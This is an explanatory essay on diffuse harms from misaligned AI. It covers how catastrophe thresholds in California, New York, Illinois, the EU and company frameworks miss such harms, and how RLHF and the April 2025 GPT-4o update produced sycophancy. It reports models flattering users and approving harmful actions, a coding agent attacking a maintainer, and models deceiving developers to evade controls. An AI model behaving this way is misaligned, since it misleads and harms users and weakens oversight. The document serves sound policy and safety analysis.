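# Diffuse harms from misaligned AI models: small or scattered harms that no single-incident threshold counts

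## What a diffuse harm is

A diffuse harm is spread over many people, interactions or months, and is large in total although no single event in it is large. Air pollution is a familiar example, since the exhaust from a whole city's cars shortens lives even though no one car does noticeable harm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can cause diffuse harm because hundreds of millions of people take advice from a handful of them, and a fault in one model can reach all of its users. Laws and company policies on catastrophic AI risk mostly cover single large events, so a harm that arrives in small or scattered pieces can grow very large without meeting their thresholds.

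### Training and misalignment

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next one more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but does not necessarily answer questions well. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. People, or other models in their place, compare answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. For tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result, training can reward answers that pass the check.

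Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions or its users' interests without being asked to. Developers want answers that are true and good for the user, but they can only reward answers that a rater liked or a checker passed. Where the two differ, the model can learn habits in training that nobody chose. A well-known example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al.) traces sycophancy to training methods meant to make models helpful, including optimization for user satisfaction.

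A model can be misaligned without having a hidden goal or a plan. A steady tendency to tell people what they hope to hear is enough. The word "misalignment" often has a more dramatic sense, though. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) drew 13 categories of large-scale risk from 86 academic papers, and the one category it describes in terms of misalignment also covers loss of control and rogue AI. Developers' intentions and users' interests can also conflict. For example, a company might want its chatbot to keep people talking late into the night. A chatbot that did so would still be misaligned under the definition, because acting against users' interests is sufficient even when the developer intended it.

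### One model, many users

ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million by October and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. OpenAI has since announced 1.2 billion. Gemini, its main rival, has more than 1 billion monthly users, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026).

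These numbers are less exact than they look. They count the users of a product, which may run on several models at once, and they may count some people twice. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a study from OpenAI and academic researchers identified account holders by their log-ins and everyone else by browser cookies, so a person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, could appear more than once. Even if the true figure were half the announced one, it would still be in the hundreds of millions.

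No human adviser has that many clients. A doctor who reassures patients too readily affects a few thousand of them, and another doctor nearby has different faults. A model's fault recurs in every conversation that triggers it, and it tends to bias the answers in the same direction each time.

### The definition in numbers

Suppose that N people use a model for a year. For person number 1, let Δp₁ be the amount by which the model's fault raises the chance of a given harm above the baseline, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the model or without the fault. Let s₁ be how bad the harm would be, and so on for everyone else. The expected total is then

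H = Δp₁s₁ + Δp₂s₂ + … + Δp_N s_N

The harm is diffuse when H is large but the worst single event contributing to it is small, or at least below the size that triggers a law or policy. A single-incident threshold is a trigger of this kind, which counts harm only if one event causes a set amount of it.

In an invented example, a model has 800 million users, and a flaw in its answers, perhaps slightly careless advice about medicines or ladders, raises each user's yearly risk of a serious injury by one in a million. The expected total is 800 serious injuries a year. That is 16 times the figure of 50 people killed or seriously injured in California's law on the most advanced models, but that figure applies to a single incident. These injuries happen separately, about 15 a week, in different countries and hospitals, and each looks like an isolated accident.

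The one-in-a-million figure is illustrative and doesn't describe any real model. But with 800 million users, the yearly total passes 50 if the added risk exceeds one in 16 million, and no user could notice a difference that small.

Incident records also have trouble capturing diffuse harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI risks, defines an AI incident broadly, as an event, a set of circumstances or a sequence of events in which an AI system leads to harm. This definition could include a diffuse harm, but somebody has to notice the incident and connect it to a system before it can be counted. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases, and acknowledges that it leaves out many harms that don't occur as discrete incidents, such as the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions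 on human relationships. The database also depends on journalists' reports, which favour spectacular incidents.

### Four patterns

There are four distinct ways harm can be large in total without any large event, and different evidence would reveal each one.

A model can do slight harm to very many people. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of 18 months of Reddit posts, found users complaining of hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. The harms they described ranged from lost productivity to incorrect tax advice to a general mistrust of information. The study also sets aside many posts about frustration with AI as routine usability complaints that are probably a low priority for policymakers. That judgment is fair for each post on its own, but it lets a slight harm to millions escape notice, because every instance is a routine complaint. Forum posts cannot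 show how common the harm is, because people choose whether to post. That requires measuring its prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages in which it occurs in a given period.

A model can also do severe harm to a few people scattered among its many users. The 800 injuries follow this pattern, as would the harm from a model that served nearly everyone well but failed badly with people in a mental-health crisis. Any one case might be grave enough for a lawsuit or a newspaper story, but the number of cases and their shared cause stay hidden.

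In other cases the harm builds up in one person over months. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same account, learn which explanations the user accepts and tailor its reassurance to them, until the user finds it hard to consider alternatives. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it happens in every system. They argue more generally that accumulation involves more than adding up small failures. Repetition can make a claim seem more credible, requests for information become more persuasive once trust has grown, and details shared for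 separate tasks can reveal much more in combination. A developer who samples a model's answers and finds nothing unacceptable has therefore learned little about whether sustained use is safe.

The remaining pattern is harm to a shared institution that no individual feels. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) understands harm as the wrongful setback of an interest, and distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. Her running example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Discrimination against one person is individual harm, and the sum of such harms across the affected group is collective harm. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that all members of a society hold, including those whom the system never scans. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its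 citizens equally. Smuha holds that societal harm goes beyond the sum of the individual harms. She adds that it tends to appear late and to come from widespread or repeated practice, seldom from a single occurrence.

Smuha classes both slight harm to millions and severe harm to a scattered few as collective harms, and harm to an institution as societal harm. If much of the electorate consulted a model that leaned slightly toward one side of a political dispute, the model might change the result of a close election without leaving any voter worse off in a way that voter could identify. The total H would omit this harm because it adds up only harms to individual people. Measuring harm to an institution requires some other measure of the institution's health, which Smuha concedes is difficult to find for something as abstract as the rule of law. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because individuals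 often do not know that a system has affected them, and those who do may have suffered too little harm to justify the cost of a challenge.

### Misuse, accidents and the effects of adoption

"Diffuse" describes how small or scattered a harm is, and "misaligned" describes its cause. This distinction makes it easier to tell diffuse harms caused by misaligned models from three related concepts.

In misuse, a user deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Hoffmann classes misuse as intentional harm, along with systems built to harm and cyberattacks on AI systems. Her unintentional category covers AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what she calls integration harm, an unintended consequence of using a system in a particular setting. Most harm from misalignment belongs with the AI failures. Misuse can also be diffuse, as when a swindler sends a million people a message that a model wrote,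 but the remedies differ. Banning the swindler's account helps against fraud but doesn't stop a model from misleading honest users.

A large accident may have the same cause as a diffuse harm, but it happens as a single event. If a misaligned model shut down a power grid, investigators would have a time, a place and a log to examine. The distinction is not absolute. Li and colleagues point out that a slow build-up may contain recognizable incidents, and that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe.

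Of the related problems, the effects of AI adoption are the hardest to distinguish from diffuse harms caused by misaligned models, because they are often just as diffuse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of a government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. Officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that its author cares and has put in effort. Once everybody drafts with AI, that sign loses its value, and officials can misread what the public wants even though every letter is genuine and every model did as its user asked. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, argues that such cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside European Union rules. The literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more of the economy and government, is also largely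 about such effects.

Most harms caused by misalignment can be distinguished from those caused by wide adoption by asking which would disappear if the same number of people used a model that did what its developers intend and served its users' interests. The harm from flattery would disappear, but the congested comment process would remain. The test is harder to apply in some cases. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a flattening of public opinion among the side effects of current alignment methods. No developer set out to produce it, but it is not clear that a model giving a million people the same sensible answer would be acting against anyone in particular.

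### Three hard cases

Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images cause diffuse harm, with very many victims and no single large event. Hoffmann reports dozens of such incidents in the database, a surge as the apps became easier to find, and victims who are overwhelmingly women and girls. This is misuse rather than misalignment, because a user asked for each image and, in many of these apps, the developer built the tool for that purpose. The case is less clear when a general-purpose model complies even though its developer trained it to refuse. The model is then acting against its developer's intentions, but a user still asked for the harm, so it counts as misuse together with a failed safeguard. A model that sexualized a photograph when the user had only asked for better lighting would be misaligned.

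Skill loss from relying on a model can be an effect of adoption or of misalignment. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may learn less, which Hoffmann mentions as a way users harm themselves without malice on anyone's part. If the model does the task faithfully, the lost skill is an effect of adoption, much like the decline of mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. But if the student asks for help understanding a proof, and the model gives the finished proof because raters in training preferred complete answers, the model is misaligned because it works against the student's stated interest. Both kinds of loss probably occur, often in the same student, so total skill loss would overstate the harm from misalignment. The relevant measure is the difference in skill loss between students who use the model as it is and similar students who use one that teaches when asked to teach.

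The third case is a flaw that helps some users and harms others. Li and colleagues cite studies in which users of AI companions felt less lonely for a while after using them. The warmth that comforts one user might lead another to seek reassurance again and again, and an average over the two would show no effect. Research on social media gives some reason to expect such a split. In one study of adolescents that Li and colleagues describe, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and small or absent for the rest.

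Whether to call this a diffuse harm depends on the baseline. A model might, again with invented numbers, prevent 1,000 serious injuries a year by giving good advice and cause 800 through a flaw. That is 200 fewer injuries than if the model didn't exist, but 800 more than if the flaw were repaired. The second comparison is better for judging misalignment, because a developer could remove the flaw. With companionship and comfort, however, the same behaviour may both help and harm, so a repair would also take away some of the relief. The harm to the people it hurts is still diffuse harm, but a developer has to weigh it against the real loss to the people it helps before deciding whether to change the model.

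## How catastrophe thresholds are written

In September 2025 California became the first US state to impose safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires them to publish safety plans and report certain incidents. Most of these duties depend on one definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois have since copied almost word for word.

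### California's definition

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a set size. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

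- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

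Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must summarize their assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A single death or bodily injury can also qualify if it results from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its parameters. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also qualifies, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

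### Mass sycophancy under the definition

Suppose the flaw in the earlier invented example, which caused 800 serious injuries a year among 800 million users, is sycophancy. The model tells people who want to stop taking a medicine or have planned a dangerous climb that their judgment is sound.

The risk is probably foreseeable, since developers know that training can produce sycophancy. Material contribution is harder to establish, and SB 53 doesn't define it. Someone who had half decided to stop taking a medicine might have stopped anyway, so the model's part in any one injury is uncertain. But if users of a repaired model suffered 800 fewer injuries a year, the original model's contribution to the total would be clear. The law leaves open whether a court could rely on such statistical evidence.

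The 800 victims far exceed the threshold of 50. However, the law doesn't define "serious injury" either, so it's unclear whether a psychotic episode would count. This matters because much of the harm from sycophancy may be psychological. The financial threshold also looks easy to reach at this scale, because a loss of $1.25 for each of 800 million users comes to $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, so money lost on a bad investment might qualify, but wasted time and broken friendships would not.

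The example fails the single-incident requirement because the injuries follow from hundreds of separate conversations. A lawyer might reply that the incident was the release of the flawed model, which led to all the injuries. The law doesn't define "incident", which leaves room for this argument. But the incident has to involve the model doing something on the list, which suggests an act by the model rather than a company's decision to release it.

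Even if that argument succeeded, the list of conduct would not cover mass sycophancy. Telling people that their plans are good is not weapons assistance, a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. California treats encouraging suicide as a separate crime, which the list omits. A sycophantic model also doesn't evade the control of its developer or users in the ordinary sense. The developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, and users get the agreement they seem to want. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not bring mass sycophancy under SB 53 unless legislators also widened the list.

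SB 53 would not require a developer that knew about all 800 injuries to mention them in its framework or release report, or to notify the Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects certain employees who disclose dangers to public health, but only when the danger results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who disclosed the injuries would have to rely on other laws for protection, and SB 53 leaves those laws in force. From January 2027, a state department must annually review the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

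### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk as SB 53 does, including the single-incident requirement and the three kinds of conduct. Its reporting rules are stricter. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The maximum penalty is $3 million for each repeated violation, compared with $1 million per violation in California. From 2028, New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law. The office therefore has more room to reconsider the definition than California's review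 does.

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states, so mass sycophancy falls outside it for the same reasons.

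### Serious incidents in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for a serious incident. Its definition, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

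Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets out the details. Signatories have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, which explicitly includes mental health. The period starts when they become aware of their model's involvement, and it is enough to suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

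These rules cover some patterns of diffuse harm better than others. When severe harm affects a few scattered people, each injury is a serious incident, and a company can combine similar incidents in one report if they happen close together. Harm that builds up in one person over months can also qualify once that person becomes seriously ill, because the Code accepts approximate start and end dates. Slight harm to millions of people never qualifies, because nobody's harm is serious. A slight bias in political answers would count only if it breached an obligation protecting fundamental rights.

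Even for the scattered injuries, the company needs to connect its model to particular cases. A report has to describe the chain of events that led to the harm and, in its final form, analyse the model outputs involved. Suppose 10 in every million users would have a serious injury of this sort each year anyway, and the flaw raises the number to 11. Among 800 million users, there would be 8,800 injuries a year, 800 of them caused by the flaw. Without further evidence, the chance that the flaw caused any given injury is only 1 in 11, which is hardly a reasonable likelihood. Conversation logs would settle some cases, for example if a user asked about a climb and fell the next day. For the others, the company could be confident that its model was injuring hundreds of people without being obliged to report any particular case.

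The Code asks for patterns found in post-market monitoring, which means watching how a model behaves and what it causes after release. But signatories provide these patterns only as background to a serious incident they are already reporting, so a pattern alone doesn't trigger a report.

### Systemic risk

The AI Act's second concept, systemic risk, comes much closer to diffuse harm. A systemic risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a single event or a set number of victims.

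Every signatory to the Code must assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", achieved by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Sycophancy can distort the beliefs of a large population, but a tendency learned in training isn't obviously strategic, and the model may treat all its users alike without targeting anyone.

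Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes. Its list of possible causes includes misalignment with human intent, a tendency to hallucinate and the number of people who use a model. Mass sycophancy fits this description well. A company might object, with some basis in the text, that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities because weaker models flatter their users too. But a more capable model may flatter more convincingly and may reach more people.

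If the company treats sycophancy as a systemic risk, it has to analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and report the results to the AI Office. Otherwise, regulators still receive reports under the serious-incident rules, but only of cases that someone has traced to the model.

### The companies' own thresholds

Leading AI companies wrote their own catastrophe thresholds before SB 53 required them to publish frameworks. They revise these policies often, so each definition applies only to the version it appears in.

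Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or did economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Both figures are far above California's. The definition didn't say the harm had to come from a single incident, but OpenAI tracked a capability under the framework only if, among other conditions, the resulting harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. A slow harm that the company could stop by replacing the model would not obviously meet that condition, even if it had already hurt many people. The original 2023 version had listed persuasion among the risks to track. OpenAI removed it in 2025 and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

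Anthropic used similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. The company described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Direct causation is a stricter test than California's material contribution, and it is especially hard to apply to flattery, which does most of its harm through users' own decisions. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic recognized that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

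Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a number of deaths. Its September 2025 version added a harmful manipulation threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Of the thresholds in these three policies, this one comes closest to covering diffuse influence, because the changes could occur over many interactions. But the framework treats manipulation as a form of misuse, so a model that swayed its users without anyone asking it to would fit this threshold poorly.

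### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the cases they are meant to. They drew on AI law and on established rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation to design a procedure with eight criteria, then applied it to ten incidents.

An assessor using the procedure first asks whether AI was a cause of the incident and whether the incident is within scope. Some incidents, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, go straight to the highest level of response even if nobody has been hurt yet. For the others, the assessor checks whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones and, if so, judges them together. The assessor then identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a five-level scale. The remaining criteria are whether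 the incident has spread across borders, whether it has done irreversible damage there, and whether it was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. The outcome is "escalate" if the incident needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls for support or shared information, and "discard" if it needs no international response.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Claude Code; sexualized deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from conversations with chatbots; Russian influence campaigns using AI-written news; websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data |
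| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI involvement; military targeting systems, as out of scope; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Of these cases, the psychological harm from chatbots is the most relevant to diffuse harm from misaligned models, because the deepfakes and the propaganda were misuse. No single conversation was severe enough to escalate, and Gomez and colleagues found that nobody could tell whether the harm in an individual interaction would have happened without AI. The case escalated only because the procedure allowed assessors to group conversations with a shared root cause. SB 53 has no equivalent step, although EU rules already require financial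 firms to combine computer failures that share a cause.

The grouping was less clear-cut than the table makes it look. By the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the psychological harm nor the deepfakes reached level 4 (severe harm) in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the procedure had no way to combine those scores. Gomez and colleagues still classified both as severe enough to escalate, which seems to have required some judgment beyond the written scale. They designed the procedure as well as applying it, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently. Ten selected incidents can show how a rule misses a harm, but not how often this happens.

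Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead authorities to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters becomes reportable only after someone has died or been injured. International health rules, in contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox immediately.
- **Judging each incident alone.** At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour. One image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the researchers put the whole series at 4 or 5.
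- **Thresholds that are hard to use.** Before a developer can detect a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, someone has to list those obligations and work out what a breach would look like in the developer's data. California's figures are easy to apply but leave a gap below them. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall short of both.
- **Treating ongoing harms as events.** Reporting rules assume that something happened at a certain time, which is not true of harms that continue for months at a low level.

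Catastrophe thresholds miss diffuse harm mostly because they apply to each incident separately and focus on events. Waiting for confirmation matters less, because a diffuse harm may go on for months before anyone notices it.

### Standing conditions

Gomez and colleagues call an ongoing, diffuse harm a standing condition. It affects a large population, usually at low severity, and has no clear beginning, no point of resolution and no single incident to isolate. Unlike a hazard, which might cause harm in the future, a standing condition is already hurting people.

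Their main example is psychological harm among ChatGPT users. They write that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but this merges two separate estimates. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups were roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people, and some people may belong to both.

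Neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been just as ill without it, and some may have found help through it. The number harmed could be a small fraction of either group and still be far above 50.

A developer would have trouble reporting a continuous harm, because California asks for the date of the incident and the EU's Code asks for start and end dates and a chain of events. Gomez and colleagues found with their own procedure that adapting the criteria doesn't remove the problem. A continuous harm among users all over the world always meets the tests for spreading across borders. If that is enough to trigger a response, the alarm is constant and soon becomes uninformative, but if it isn't, authorities never hear about the harm. They therefore propose setting a tolerance for the rate of harm, much as banks do for fraud, and requiring action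 when the rate exceeds it.

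## Sycophancy: how training produces it and what it does to users

Setting a sensible tolerance for a harm requires knowing how often it happens and how much damage it does. For sycophancy, researchers partly know both. They can explain why training produces it and have run controlled experiments on thousands of people, and two companies have published counts from real conversations. But the experiments and the counts measure different things, so multiplying them does not give the total harm.

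### How rewarding approval teaches agreement

The usual way to train a model on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) show mathematically how this method can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

Developers first use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the scores r are fitted to the rule

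P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a wider gap between two scores means that raters favour the higher-scoring answer more consistently. Suppose, in an invented example, that a user states a false belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees over one that corrects it in 55% of comparisons. Some raters may share the belief, and others may find the correction rude. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

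Developers next train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the optimization pressure, or how hard training pushes toward high scores. In the example, if all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^β. A model that originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time will then agree 23% of the time at β = 1, 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10, while the raters' preference for agreement stays at 55%.

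Real answers vary in their scores. Allowing for this, Shapira and colleagues prove that training raises the rate of agreement exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with e^(βr) among the original model's answers, where r is an answer's score and β is the strength of the training pressure. This means agreeing answers must be overrepresented among those that score well. Under light pressure, comparing the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers is enough to tell whether agreement will increase. Under heavy pressure, exceptional scores matter more, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model agree more often even if corrections score better on average.

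The effect almost disappears if the original model hardly ever agrees with the false belief. With a starting rate of 0.1%, the model in the example would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 10. Sycophancy should therefore be a smaller problem for well-known facts than for personal advice, where a model could plausibly answer in several ways.

In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favour agreement and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement, subtracted from the reward model's score, that is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Any sycophancy the model had before this training would remain.

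### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a clearly sycophantic version of GPT‑4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that short statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave a much fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them. The training rewarded answers for, among other things, being correct, helpful and safe, following the company's written rules for model behaviour, and pleasing users. The relative weight of these qualities shaped the finished model's behaviour.

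The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

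OpenAI put the new version through its usual review. Results generally looked good on test questions covering mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those with the new model seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mainly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

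Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

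The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users like sycophantic answers. The test therefore had the same bias as the training signal. OpenAI noticed within days partly because the change was sudden and blatant. A milder shift spread over several updates would have been harder to see.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs signal. Neither of its two statements includes an estimate of how many people the update harmed. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good, and to let volunteers try some new versions first.

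### Advice about a quarrel

The April update was an extreme case, but many models approve of what users do more readily than people would. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, for social sycophancy, which is excessive approval of a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can be sycophantic in this way even when it contradicts the user. If a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it disagrees with the user's statement but still flatters them.

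In one of the study's examples, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

The researchers counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done, and calculated the share that approved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved in 39% of cases. The models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also approved of 47% of the harmful actions, such as lying and forging a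 signature, described in a third set of 6,560 statements.

In the third set, the typical model gave an explicit verdict on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of all the statements. The other replies may still have been harmful, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. The Reddit figure may overstate sycophancy because the researchers selected posts where the community had blamed the writer, so a model that disagreed with the community for any reason, including plain error, would appear sycophantic. They report that the result holds against other human judgments, but a fuller test would also include posts where the community had sided with the writer.

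Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They registered their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. In two experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

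| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, probably because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Even so, a full-point change in how right someone feels is large for one short conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those given non-sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given sycophantic ones.

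Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as AI-written made a significant difference to these effects. People trusted replies labelled as AI less and rated them lower, but the replies influenced them just as much, so a warning label would probably do little. The effects also held across age, personality and attitudes to AI, although sycophantic replies influenced people more if they thought the adviser was objective.

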